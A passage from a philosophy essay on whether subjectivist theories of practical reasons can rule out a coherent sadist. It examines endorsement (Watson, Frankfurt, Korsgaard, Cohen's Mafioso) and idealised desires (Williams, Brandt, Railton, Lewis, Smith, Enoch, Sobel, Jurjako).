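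Watson's own account separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet he places no value on doing so, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh. A person's values, on this account, are the principles and ends they would calmly and without self-deception put forward as making up a good and defensible life.

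Watson thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. Once they have an answer, they want the desire to take that course to prevail. So the ashamed Helen's second-order desire to be rid of her grudge is a by-product of the value she places on treating people fairly. This seems right about most people. Few spend much time ranking their own desires, and those who want to be kinder generally have a particular person in mind.

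Watson does allow that a desire nobody values can provide one sort of reason. If the grudge is making Helen wretched, she has a reason to get rid of it. But satisfying a desire is only one way of getting rid of it, and he mentions tranquillizers and cold showers as others. Helen could equally well ask to move to another office.

Subjectivists cannot adopt this account without changing it. Watson ties valuing something to thinking it good, which raises the same difficulty as Hausman's account of preferences as judgments. A subjectivist has to understand valuing as a settled kind of caring that a person is prepared to live by and defend. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the proud Helen can meet this standard. Even when she is calm, she can explain to a friend why people who take what is hers ought to suffer for it.

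### Why approval should outrank the desire

A second-order desire can't get its authority from being about other desires. Watson describes people who now judge sexual pleasure to be worthwhile but still feel inhibited by a puritan upbringing. Suppose such a man also wishes he had no sexual desires. This wish is a second-order desire, but it is left over from his childhood and conflicts with his considered judgment that sexual pleasure is worthwhile. If second-order desires always had authority over first-order ones, he would have no reason to do what he himself thinks worth doing.

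A common answer is that the approving desire represents the agent. Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain, which makes it more truly his own, and withdraws himself from the craving. But the grudge is Helen's too, and anyone who says it isn't really her must explain which part of her is. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, rejects the idea that the self is a part of a person's psychology, made up of the traits without which the person would no longer be himself. He thinks philosophers who believe in such a self confuse what is central to someone's sense of who he is with what makes him the same person over time. If Velleman is right, Helen has no inner self whose preferences count for more.

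A defender of the answer could appeal instead to Helen's picture of herself, which the grudge doesn't fit. But people's pictures of themselves are often flattering. A father who thinks of himself as patient but shouts at his children most evenings would not learn much about his values by consulting that picture.

Coherence offers a better answer. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a view close to Street's and proposes that an agent is the coherent set of her values. He adds "coherent" to Watson's account to stop the regress. If a desire got its authority from a further desire, that desire would need a source of authority too, but fitting with the rest of what a person values is not a further desire. Helen likes Simon's wife, thinks the promotion was fair, and has always despised office feuds. Her shame fits with these attitudes, but her grudge doesn't. Street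 reasons the same way about the woman with the nut allergy.

On this answer, a desire's order does not matter. Coherence favours Helen's second-order desire over her grudge, but it favours the puritan's first-order desires over his wish to be rid of them, and both results seem correct. The drawback is that the outcome depends on what else the person happens to value. If someone's other values were mostly vindictive, coherence would count against an isolated pang of pity.

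Approval that lasts might also seem to deserve more authority than approval that doesn't, but lasting a long time is not enough. Watson observes that some desires colour people's judgment while they are present, so that a man may sincerely think revenge worthwhile for ten minutes, but not before or after. Approval that depends on the desire in this way is hardly an independent check on it. Watson also describes an aversion to divorce, acquired in childhood, that persists even though the person sees no justification for staying married. Similarly, an addict's craving may be steadier than anything else in his life, and families have kept up feuds for generations.

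Stability is probably best treated as evidence of coherence, since an approval that lasts overnight is more likely to be connected to the other things a person cares about. If so, the authority of endorsement comes from those connections, and the second-order desire is mainly a sign of them. This explains Helen's shame without appealing to a hierarchy of desires or a hidden true self. It gives a person who lacks such connections no reason to be ashamed.

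### Korsgaard's test

Korsgaard turns endorsement into a test that people apply whenever they deliberate. She says that a lower animal's attention is fixed on the world, and it acts on its desires. Human beings can step back from a desire and must then decide whether it is a reason to act. On her account, surviving this reflection is what makes a desire a reason. She rejects the realist view that people could settle the question by detecting some independent value in the thing desired.

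One of Korsgaard's examples shows how far the questioning can go. A lawyer's client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy the later will without anyone knowing. The thought fills her with disapproval, but she has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts usually do harm. Since this one would do good, her disapproval seems baseless to her, and she is inclined to set it aside and do what is useful. Korsgaard then asks why usefulness should move her, since an inclination to be useful is no more a reason by itself than an inclination to be honest.

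Korsgaard uses the case to argue that reflective endorsement must apply to particular motives, not only to general traits. The case also shows that reflection can remove a moral scruple as readily as a cruel desire, so anyone who hopes reflection will remove only the bad desires needs a further reason to expect this.

For Korsgaard, the questioning stops at a practical identity, which is "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have several. A woman may think of herself as a psychiatrist, a daughter and a Catholic, and each identity gives her reasons to act and rules out some actions. If she is tempted to gossip about a patient, she can reject the temptation because a psychiatrist doesn't do that.

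The agent tests a maxim, which is an action together with its purpose. Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to show why both parts matter. Refusing to return a weapon because you want it for yourself is a bad maxim, but refusing because its owner has gone mad and may hurt someone is a good one, even though the action is the same. A desire provides a reason if someone with the agent's practical identity could will the maxim of acting on it as a law. Otherwise, the agent must reject the maxim and has an obligation not to act on it.

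The ashamed Helen thinks of herself as a fair colleague. She considers spreading a rumour about Simon to make him suffer for getting the job, but she can't accept this as a principle for a fair colleague to live by. Her desire fails the test, and she is obliged to leave him alone. The proud Helen thinks of herself as a woman who punishes anyone who crosses her. Her desire to spread the same rumour for the same purpose passes the test, because she can easily will acting on it as a law. She would do the same to the next rival and would think less of herself if she let the matter go.

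Korsgaard knows that her test, so far, allows this. A law has to cover some range of cases, and her argument has not yet fixed that range. Someone who treats each passing desire as a reason has adopted a law of a sort, and so has an egoist whose law covers the interests of a whole life. Only a law that covers all rational beings is the moral law. Korsgaard admits that "there is still an element of relativism in the system", and tries to remove it by arguing that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity and, in the end, everyone else's. Unless that argument succeeds, the proud Helen passes the test.

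### Cohen's Mafioso

The philosopher G. A. Cohen pressed this point in a commentary published in Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who sees no merit in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping promises just because they are promises. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, which matters to him as much as moral principles matter to other people. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he is tempted to run away, but he steels himself and does it.

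The Mafioso may take no pleasure in violence and have no intrinsic desire for anyone to suffer, which makes him a harder case for Korsgaard than Caligula. She explains obligation by the way people command themselves to do things they would rather not do, and by their thought that they couldn't live with themselves otherwise. Both are true of the Mafioso. He also meets a more demanding standard of reflection than Frankfurt's. *Responsibility for Self* (Taylor, 1976) distinguishes weighing desires against each other for convenience from classing some of them as base or unworthy. The Mafioso does the latter when he resists his wish to run because running would be cowardly and base.

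Korsgaard (2010), in *Reply*, concedes that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because endorsement is what creates obligations. But she holds that reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. She thinks that if the Mafioso asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his own humanity does. If her other arguments are sound, this would commit him to valuing humanity in general and to giving up his way of life.

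The concession grants critics most of what they wanted, since it means that endorsement can give a man a real obligation to do something hideous. The rest of the answer relies on the argument about humanity. Endorsement adds only the demand to keep asking questions, and the lawyer who had read Hume did so without showing any sign of moving towards concern for other people.

Some of Korsgaard's defenders put more weight on the quality of the Mafioso's thinking. *Deep Reflection* argues that Cohen, and later Velleman, overlooked the role of inadequate reflection in immoral action. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) similarly claims that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection involves relating to others as having equal standing. Either claim would rule out the Mafioso's code, provided that "adequate" or "proper" doesn't simply mean "ending in morality". Parfit raised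 the same difficulty about "thinking clearly". If treating others as equals is part of what proper reflection means, the Mafioso fails to reflect properly, but he can say that he has reflected in some other way and ask what is wrong with it.

In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea argues that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the critical resources that people are supposed to use in sorting through their practical identities, so making laws for oneself ends in arbitrariness. It is also debatable whether a Mafioso who lives by his code is obliged to keep reflecting on it. Barros rejects the ideal, which he traces to Socrates, of examining all one's reasons for acting, and argues that a person is justified in doing so only under strict conditions. Most people would be glad to see a Mafioso question his code, but they may be less glad to see a nurse question whether her patients matter halfway through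 a night shift.

Cohen also found practical identity too weak in a different kind of case. In a passage that the blogger Downing quotes, he disputes Korsgaard's claim that obligation always involves a threat to one's identity. He says he could give nothing to distant people who are dying and remain entirely himself. He would feel bad about it, and might reflect, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". This describes ordinary indifference rather well, since many people think they should do more for strangers but go years without doing it and keep their sense of who they are. Korsgaard could answer that Cohen's discomfort shows he does identify with humanity to some extent. But then a person who felt no discomfort, the kind of person the objection was about, would seem to have no reason to help.

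Requiring endorsement improves on simple subjectivism. A subjectivist who requires it can deny that the squash player's urge gives him any reason to hit his opponent, because the urge isn't something he lives by. The same goes for the ashamed Helen, and probably for a good deal of real cruelty, since much of it is done in anger and regretted afterwards. But a desire for anything at all can be settled, defended in calm moments and supported by everything else a person values. The proud Helen's approval makes her harder to deal with. Her friends could otherwise have blamed the grudge on a bad month, but her approval makes it one of her values, and a subjectivist has to count it among her reasons.

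## Whether informed and coherent preferences would converge

The proud Helen wants Simon to be miserable because she believes he took a job that should have been hers. Suppose he actually turned the job down twice, recommended her, and accepted only after the managers told him they had ruled her out. If Helen learned this, her wish to see him suffer might disappear, along with her pride in it. Idealising subjectivists think her reasons depend on what she would want after corrections like this.

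This gives subjectivists a way to criticise a cruel desire even when the person who has it approves of it. Some subjectivists also hope that full information and clear thinking would lead everyone to the same intrinsic preferences, and that these would be decent. If so, a coherent sadist could not exist, and premise 2 of the argument against subjectivism would be false.

### The man who mistakes petrol for gin

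The usual starting point is Bernard Williams's example, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), of a man who mistakes petrol for gin. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle in front of him, so the simplest version of subjectivism implies that he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams thinks the man only believes he has such a reason.

There are two ways to describe what the man wants. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he wants it only because of a false belief, and Williams holds that such a desire provides no reason. If he wants gin, the desire is fine, but he is wrong to think this bottle would satisfy it. Either way, he has no reason to drink and has a reason to leave the bottle alone, though he doesn't know it yet. If he does drink, his desire and his false belief will explain why, and Williams grants that he will have acted rationally relative to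 that belief.

Williams describes deliberation as including not only correcting false beliefs but also finding an order in which several desires can all be satisfied, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, and working out what would satisfy a vague one, such as a wish for an entertaining evening. Deliberation also involves imagination. A man who supports a plan may stop wanting it once he imagines concretely what it would be like, and he may come to want things that had never occurred to him.

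For Williams, deliberation starts from motives the person already has. He considers someone who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If this lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would change it, Williams concludes that he has no reason to take the medicine. But he adds that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know them to be true. The same caution applies to cruel people, who might often give up their cruelty if they thought further. Williams doesn't guarantee that they would, since two people with different motives could both deliberate perfectly and still want different things.

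### Four ways to improve a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposed ideal conditions ranging from having no false beliefs to being ideally virtuous. Requiring ideal virtue would exclude sadists by definition, so only the proposals that do not mention morality matter here.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends such proposals against David Enoch's charge that subjectivists have no good rationale for idealising. He traces them to John Stuart Mill's idea that the better judge of two options is someone who knows both. Sobel points out that information can add desires as well as remove them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to eat it but would love it. Perhaps the man who walks past the drowning child would want to help if he fully grasped what was happening to her.

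Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires by what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and when they bear on the desire. Nobody may praise, threaten or moralise, so only facts and logic can change what the person wants. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it.

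After being beaten by a red-haired schoolmaster, a man might come to want red-haired people to suffer. If he repeatedly recalled all the harmless red-haired people he had met, the wish might fade. Whether it would is a question for psychologists. If the wish were too deeply ingrained to fade, it would be rational by Brandt's definition.

Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) holds that a person's good consists in what an improved version of himself would want him to want or pursue. This adviser considers the person's actual situation with full and vivid information about him and his circumstances, and makes no errors of reasoning. A sadist's adviser might foresee that cruelty will leave him friendless, and so want him to stop being cruel. But this advice concerns the sadist's own welfare, and a sadist with a loyal following might receive different advice. Railton explains moral rightness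 separately, in terms of the interests of everyone affected.

The American philosopher David Lewis put more weight on imagination. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he holds that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. As Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have full imaginative acquaintance with it. Lewis thus combines Frankfurt's second-order desires with a requirement to imagine what one is endorsing. A minister who wants to bomb a town he knows only from a map might be ashamed of that desire after imagining what the bombing would do to a single street.

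Caligula passes Lewis's test. He pictures his victims' agony as vividly as anyone could, because he wants it, and he is glad to want it. Lewis also leaves open who counts as "we". Nolan notes that if people's dispositions differ enough, someone who calls a thing valuable may be describing only his own dispositions. Caligula's statement that torture is valuable could then be true.

Michael Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is the most demanding. He builds on Williams's view of deliberation, and Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out the resulting conditions for being fully rational:

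- The agent has no false beliefs.
- The agent has all relevant true beliefs.
- The agent deliberates correctly, with enough imagination and without depression, apathy or other debilitating attitudes.
- The agent is concerned that their desires as a whole be coherent and justified.

Smith's main addition is the last of these. Overton (1996), reviewing a related paper by Smith, quotes his explanation of how it works. A person can ask whether their desires would be more coherent and unified if they added a more general desire that justified the specific ones they already have. For example, a woman who wants her sister, her neighbour and her old piano teacher to be happy, each for their own sake, might add a desire that people in general be happy. The general desire makes sense of the other three and gives her a reason to help a stranger. Smith thinks that repeating this process could create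 new intrinsic desires and destroy old ones. Overton objects that reason doesn't require a person to adopt a set of desires just because it is more unified, since many other sets might serve equally well.

A more serious difficulty is that Smith's requirements, though they go beyond the axioms of decision theory, seem just as unable to favour kindness over cruelty. If a man wants his brother, his landlord and his old piano teacher to suffer, a desire that everyone suffer would unify his desires as much as a desire that everyone flourish would unify a kind man's.

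### The squash player and her adviser

Smith also thinks that a person's reasons depend on what an idealised adviser would want. He explains why with a variation on Watson's squash player, which Tubert (2016) discusses at length in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. In Smith's version, a woman has just lost a match and wants to hit her opponent. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. On the example model, the actual player therefore has a reason to do the same. But she is so angry that she would hit her opponent if she got within reach.

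On the advice model, we ask what a fully rational version of the player would want her actual, furious self to do. The answer is to leave the court and calm down, which is clearly better advice. The model also explains why the gin drinker has an excellent reason to sniff the bottle, even though a fully informed version of him would have no need to.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, adds that good advice takes account of the downsides of self-control. He imagines a man who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. An apple would bring this man more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but he can resist the chocolate only by hurting himself. If this would hurt too much, his adviser would prefer that he eat the chocolate.

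A sadist's adviser would want different things depending on whether the adviser is still cruel. If better information had removed the cruelty, the adviser would want the actual sadist to stay away from potential victims, just as the squash player should stay away from her opponent. If the adviser still wanted people to suffer, he would want a sadist like Caligula to torture more efficiently. The advice model gives better answers about people who are angry or weak-willed, but it doesn't determine which intrinsic desires the adviser has.

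Tubert's own version does determine this, but in a way that creates a problem for anyone hoping to rule out the sadist. The adviser can criticise a desire that rests on other desires, such as a wish to take the number 5 bus to the beach when that bus goes elsewhere. But the adviser must take the desire to be at the beach as given, because it doesn't rest on any other desire that could be used to criticise it.

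Suppose a bully hurts people to win their respect. His adviser can point out that they only fear him. Or hurting people may once have won him respect, but he has since stopped caring about respect and carries on out of habit. In both cases, Tubert's account implies that his wish to hurt people gives him no reason to do so. But if he wants people to suffer for its own sake, and this wish rests on no other desire, the adviser has to accept it.

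Together, these accounts could deal with much actual cruelty. People often want others to suffer for something the victims never did, or without really understanding what the suffering will be like, or as a means to an aim it doesn't serve. The coherent sadist makes none of these mistakes. To exclude him, an idealising subjectivist has to show that clear thinking and full information would change his intrinsic preferences too.

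### Smith's convergence claim

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that informed and coherent preferences would converge. He thinks people ordinarily take morality to provide categorical reasons, which an agent has whatever they happen to want. He also thinks reasons depend on idealised desires, so morality can provide categorical reasons only if everyone's idealised desires agree. On his 1994 account, an outcome is desirable if and only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it for its own sake. If these people's desires did not converge on anything, nothing would be desirable and nobody would have any normative reasons.

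"Everyone" had to include every possible agent. Smith explains why by imagining that all actual people want only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree completely, but only by accident. If they had wanted something else, the moral facts would have been different, which is the kind of relativism he was trying to avoid. Sobel observes that if agreement among actual people were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed.

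This makes the claim so strong that a single possible agent who met all of Smith's conditions and still wanted others to suffer would refute it.

The claim allows for differences in taste. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. He treats the preference as part of a person's circumstances, so rational people could agree about what anyone in those circumstances has reason to do. Sobel considers this an advantage of the theory, because people's different tastes in ice cream had seemed to favour the Humeans.

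But the same treatment cannot extend to cruelty. Sobel borrows Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach as a matter of taste, so he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in an imagined case where he would want to be. If all rational agents treated cruelty as a taste, they might agree that anyone who wants to torture people has a reason to do it, and this agreement would give Caligula the reason that critics say he lacks. Smith needs every rational agent to treat cruelty as a matter of ideals and to share the ideal of opposing it.

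Sobel adds that full convergence would have to cover nonmoral ideals. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even in situations where they would no longer care about fashion, while others regard clothes as a matter of taste. Fully rational people would have to agree about this too.

### Did reasons need convergence?

Smith had two main arguments that reasons require convergence. One was that people who disagree about reasons must be talking about the same thing. If each person uses "reason" to mean "reason for me", they may only seem to disagree. Sobel replies that two people can disagree about what a third has reason to do. On a Humean view, they disagree about what she would want if she deliberated well, and one of them is wrong.

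Smith's other argument was that a desire that other rational people would not share is arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires lack normative significance. Sobel thinks this assumes what Smith needed to prove, because Humeans believe that a person's optional projects and tastes are what give that person reasons. He also finds the consequences absurd. If reasons depended on universal convergence, disagreement among rational agents would leave him with no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him.

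Smith now accepts part of this criticism. He writes that he was wrong to require convergence for non-moral reasons, because their arbitrariness reflects people's freedom to decide how to live. He still thinks moral reasons are categorical. This position is more plausible, since few people mind if a reason to drink beer depends on liking beer, but many object to the idea that someone has a reason not to torture only if they dislike torture.

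### The evidence for convergence

Smith's 1994 case for expecting convergence rested partly on history. He argued that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has resolved disputes that once seemed hopeless. He thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be revealed by reflection.

Sobel explains past moral agreement in other ways. Many of the arguments that produced it were factually or logically poor. Some were addressed to people who were badly placed to object, and some persuaded because of who was making them. The people who came to agree also often already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. To support his claim, Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Smith also sympathised with Parfit's suggestion that religion had held back moral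 reasoning. But much past agreement depended on religious authority, so if Parfit is right, that agreement is poor evidence of what informed and rational people would think.

Sobel's criticism seems right, and even a much better historical record would not be enough to show that all possible agents would converge. Human beings have similar bodies, long childhoods and a need for one another's help, so their agreement would tell us little about other possible agents, such as the hypothetical Caligula.

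Smith also described how argument could change what people want. He held that it is incoherent to believe something desirable without desiring it, so someone whom an argument leads to change their beliefs about what is desirable is under rational pressure to change their desires too. Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, objects that Smith has to treat such coherence relations as brute facts. Even if Smith is right, Caligula comes under this pressure only if an argument first persuades him that suffering is undesirable.

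### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith expected moral philosophers to make progress by seeking reflective equilibrium, comparing their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revising both until they fit together. He thought that as the arguments improved, ideal reasoners would come to hold the same beliefs about what is desirable, and so would have the same intrinsic desires.

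Smith now thinks this attempt to vindicate morality fails, and he credits the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with raising the problem. Reflective equilibrium can make a person's views coherent, but if the person starts with bad premises, the resulting views may be coherent and still bad. Smith therefore needed to explain which premises are credible without assuming where ideal reasoners would end up.

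He illustrates the difficulty with two excellent imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could not reasonably reject. They also have different intrinsic desires. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two is not an ideal reasoner, but it is hard to say which.

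The obvious answer is that the ideal reasoner is the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. Smith can't give this answer, because his argument would then go in a circle:

1. What is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would converge on wanting.
2. Ideal reasoners are those who argue from credible premises.
3. Credible premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable.

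Anyone trying to identify the ideal reasoners would already have to know what is desirable, which their convergence was supposed to establish. In 1994 Smith said that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to identify these faults without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. For example, the majority may think a lone dissenter is arrogant when she thinks they are guilty of group-think.

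The problem is worse in the case of a sadist. Shinger and Shcanlon at least agree that suffering is bad. Suppose Caligula joins their discussion, starting from the premise that other people's suffering is desirable. He studies their arguments, rejects their premises and makes his own views coherent. Smith's 1994 argument can't disqualify him because of his starting point, since it was supposed to explain why that starting point is mistaken. Most people would still say that his starting point disqualifies him, and they may be right.

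Smith has withdrawn his 1994 argument for convergence, which he now says leads to a dead end. He now defends a narrower claim, that all ideal agents want everyone to be helped and want not to interfere with others. He derives this claim from what it takes to be an ideal agent.

### If preferences do not converge

Many subjectivists never expected convergence. Williams thought deliberation could lead different people to different conclusions, and Jurjako says he doesn't assume that rationality would make all agents agree regardless of their beliefs, desires and other psychological features. Sobel defines a Humean theory partly by the claim that one agent's rational desires can provide reasons even if other rational agents want something else.

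It doesn't follow that the coherent sadist is possible, since fully informed people might disagree about a great deal but all oppose torture, as Shinger and Shcanlon do. To show that the sadist is possible, a Humean needs the stronger claim that cruelty can survive idealisation. Sobel's definition includes such a claim, since it requires that the procedure not rule out in principle a rational desire for any particular option. Someone who expects agreement only about torture defends a more modest claim than Smith did, but still needs to explain why Caligula's premises aren't credible.

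If the stronger claim is true, the consequences depend on which theory of reasons is correct. On Smith's 1994 theory, the sadist has no reason to torture anyone. This saves premise 4 of the argument against subjectivism, but the theory also implies that his victims have no reason to run away, which is a serious drawback. Smith (1989), defending an early form of his view, recognised that if reason contains no principles such as one requiring us to relieve pain, judgments about what is right would strictly be false. He thought philosophers might then prefer to revise the idea of rightness to make it relative.

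On a Humean theory, a sadist whose cruelty would survive idealisation has a reason to torture, and that reason is conclusive if none of his other idealised preferences outweighs it. His victims have reasons to escape, and anyone who cares about them has a reason to lock him up. They could all know every relevant fact and agree about what each of them has reason to do. The others can call him cruel and try to stop him, but they can't truly tell him he is overlooking a reason to spare his victims.

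Humeans do not have to say this about every cruel person. The man who hates red-haired people, the bully who wants respect and the minister with his map may all have preferences they would lose if they saw more clearly what they were doing. The man at the pond might also care about the drowning child if he vividly imagined her terror. If he would still feel nothing, a Humean theory implies that he has no reason to pull her out unless saving her would serve something he wants, even though a passer-by who cares about her does have a reason.

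## Which idealisation, and what entitles a subjectivist to it

The man at the pond might want to save the child if he vividly imagined her terror, yet remain unmoved if he only learned the facts. Idealising subjectivists therefore have to say which improvement counts. Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Smith each gave a different answer. A realist can choose between them by asking which improvement makes people better at noticing what matters. Subjectivists think nothing matters to an agent until the agent's attitudes make it matter, so they need some other way to choose.

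### The watch with a flat battery

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, doubts that subjectivists are entitled to idealise desires. People charge and clean a watch so that it shows the right time, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Suppose instead that the reading on a particular watch made it the time. Then whatever the watch showed would be correct, and nobody would have a reason to charge it to make it more accurate. Enoch thinks subjectivists treat desires like the second watch. If desires make things valuable, it is unclear what could be wrong with the desires people already have.

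A subjectivist might answer that idealised desires give the right results and actual desires don't. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but points out that many theories could be made to fit the right results. A good fit doesn't explain why idealised desires should determine what is valuable. If fit is the only reason to idealise, the subjectivist seems to have known which answers were acceptable and then looked for a procedure that would produce them.

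Another answer, which Enoch credits to Lewis, is that idealisation matches how people think. Someone unsure about moving to the country will spend a week there in February before deciding. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to get right. Their habits fit better with the view that informed desires detect value than with the view that they create it. He allows that subjectivists can escape this objection by admitting that the ordinary assumption is mistaken and offering a replacement for it. Sobel observes that Enoch concedes a lot here, because many of the best-known idealisers meant their theories as replacements.

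Giving up idealisation would also cause problems. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if an act were wrong for you just when you disapproved of it, you could never be mistaken about right and wrong. You could therefore never make moral progress and would have no reason to reflect.

### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel thinks subjectivists have always had a good reason to idealise. He asks how a company might find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers would cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste didn't spoil the same flavour in every trial. They could do this without knowing which flavour would win, and without supposing that one flavour really was the best. The independent fact they want the taster to grasp is what each flavour tastes like.

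Information does the same for desires generally. Sobel quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a person with a "perfect forecast" of what getting something would be like. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without realising how unhappy they would make each other. In a sense, she doesn't want the marriage she would actually have. If a thing is good for a person because she wants it, subjectivists need to distinguish wanting that thing from wanting what she mistakenly imagines it to be, which they can do by appealing to informed desires.

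Sobel also doubts that idealisers designed their theories to guarantee particular answers. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, and a philosopher with that aim would hardly choose a procedure with unknown results.

Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because their main motive is to connect people's reasons and their good with those people as they are. Sobel replies that a traveller who asks local people where to eat does not regard the desires she forms on their advice as alien to her. Actual desires can be more alien to a person, as Helen's grudge is to her when she is ashamed of it.

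Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. A critic could still ask why a desire should gain authority by fitting its object more closely, since the woman who longs for her sweetheart cares about marrying him just as much as an informed person would. But wanting something does seem to require some grasp of what it is, and Sobel's explanation is a natural extension of subjectivism.

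However, it justifies less than many idealisers want. It supports giving people an accurate idea of their options, but it doesn't obviously support making them calm, unifying their desires or making them kind. Caligula knows precisely what his victims' agony is like and wants them to feel it, so by Sobel's standard his desire is as genuinely for its object as any desire could be.

A person may be unable to form even an accurate idea of every option. Sobel himself pointed out in earlier work that someone can't compare all their possible first kisses by experiencing them, because after the earlier kisses they could no longer experience the later ones as somebody who had never kissed anyone.

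### Reasons and colours

Jurjako's account of reasons also includes an idealisation, since it makes reasons depend on what an agent would be disposed to do if rational. For example, the fact that a pan is hot is a reason for Ana to use a cloth just when Ana, if rational, would be disposed to use one because the pan is hot. Jurjako calls this a response-dependence account, because facts count as reasons because of how agents would respond to them. By "rational" he means something fairly thin, mainly a disposition to avoid self-defeating patterns of thought, desire and action. He leaves the details open and expects people to refine them in light of experience.

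Jurjako has two replies to Enoch. One is to accept that people ordinarily think of reasons as objective, but argue that they should change their minds. He compares reasons with colours, which seem to belong to objects whether or not anyone sees them. Some philosophers think the science of vision shows that objects have colours only in relation to creatures with colour vision. On such a view, green might be whatever ordinary perceivers judge to be green in normal light. A lettuce in a darkroom would still be green, even if it looks black under the red lamp.

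This is a good reply to the watch example. A property can depend on how people respond without every response being equally good. Jurjako thinks a subjectivist may idealise as long as the idealisation makes sense of the difference between seeming to have a reason and having one.

But the comparison leaves the choice of conditions for reasons unexplained. Daylight is a convenient standard for colour, and if people had picked candlelight, the main result would have been different colour names for some things. With reasons, the choice of conditions could determine whether a man has a reason to torture someone. Attila Tanyi makes a related point in a 2026 symposium on Jurjako's book. Learning that colours depend on perceivers changes little that people care about, but if reasons turn out not to be objective, they might no longer be reasons at all.

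Jurjako answers that his account keeps a normative notion, rationality, so it doesn't eliminate reasons. Sun worries that moral reasons in particular would lose their point if they depended on people's attitudes. Jurjako suspects that moral practice would survive, because people are social and most will usually find it reasonable to follow shared norms. That may be true, but he grants that some rational people might not find this reasonable, and the coherent sadist is one of them.

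Another commentator, Voin Milevski, suspects that the account is circular. If correct judgments about reasons are simply those a rational agent would endorse, there may be no independent way to tell correct judgments from incorrect ones. Jurjako replies that his account concerns what makes a fact a reason, and that how we find out which facts are reasons is a separate question, as it is with colour. This reply works if we can describe rationality without mentioning reasons, but if being rational included responding to the right reasons, Milevski would have a point.

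Jurjako's other reply is that people may not ordinarily think of reasons as objective. Enoch's claim about ordinary thought is partly psychological, so researchers can test it. Jurjako cites work by Thomas Pölzler and colleagues, who designed studies to draw out people's reflective judgments about morality instead of their first reactions. They conclude that it is far from clear whether ordinary people are straightforward objectivists.

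Tanyi objects that studies in this area often conflict and often record unconsidered opinions, and Sun thinks the studies are best read as neutral about whether morality is objective. Jurjako answers that neutral results are enough, since he only needs to undermine Enoch's claim that ordinary thought presupposes objective values.

He is right about that, but even clear results would not justify an idealisation. Suppose nearly everyone in a survey agreed that two people could disagree about breaking a promise and both be right. This would be evidence that they don't think of promise-keeping as objective, but it wouldn't show whether they think its rightness depends on a person's present desires, their informed desires or the customs of their society.

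### The case for actual desires

In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, Reitsma (2026) argues that subjectivists should stop idealising. He retells Williams's petrol example with a bar-goer called Sippy, and argues that subjectivists can explain why Sippy has no reason to drink without mentioning what an idealised Sippy would want. They need only his actual desire for a gin and tonic, the facts about the glass, and the principle that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take means that actually achieve it.

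Sippy has still reasoned well, since waiters almost never serve poison. Reitsma distinguishes how well someone reasons from what is most advisable for them to do. A traveller in a hurry takes the shorter road, with no way of knowing that it is flooded. Her reasoning is impeccable, even though taking the longer road is more advisable.

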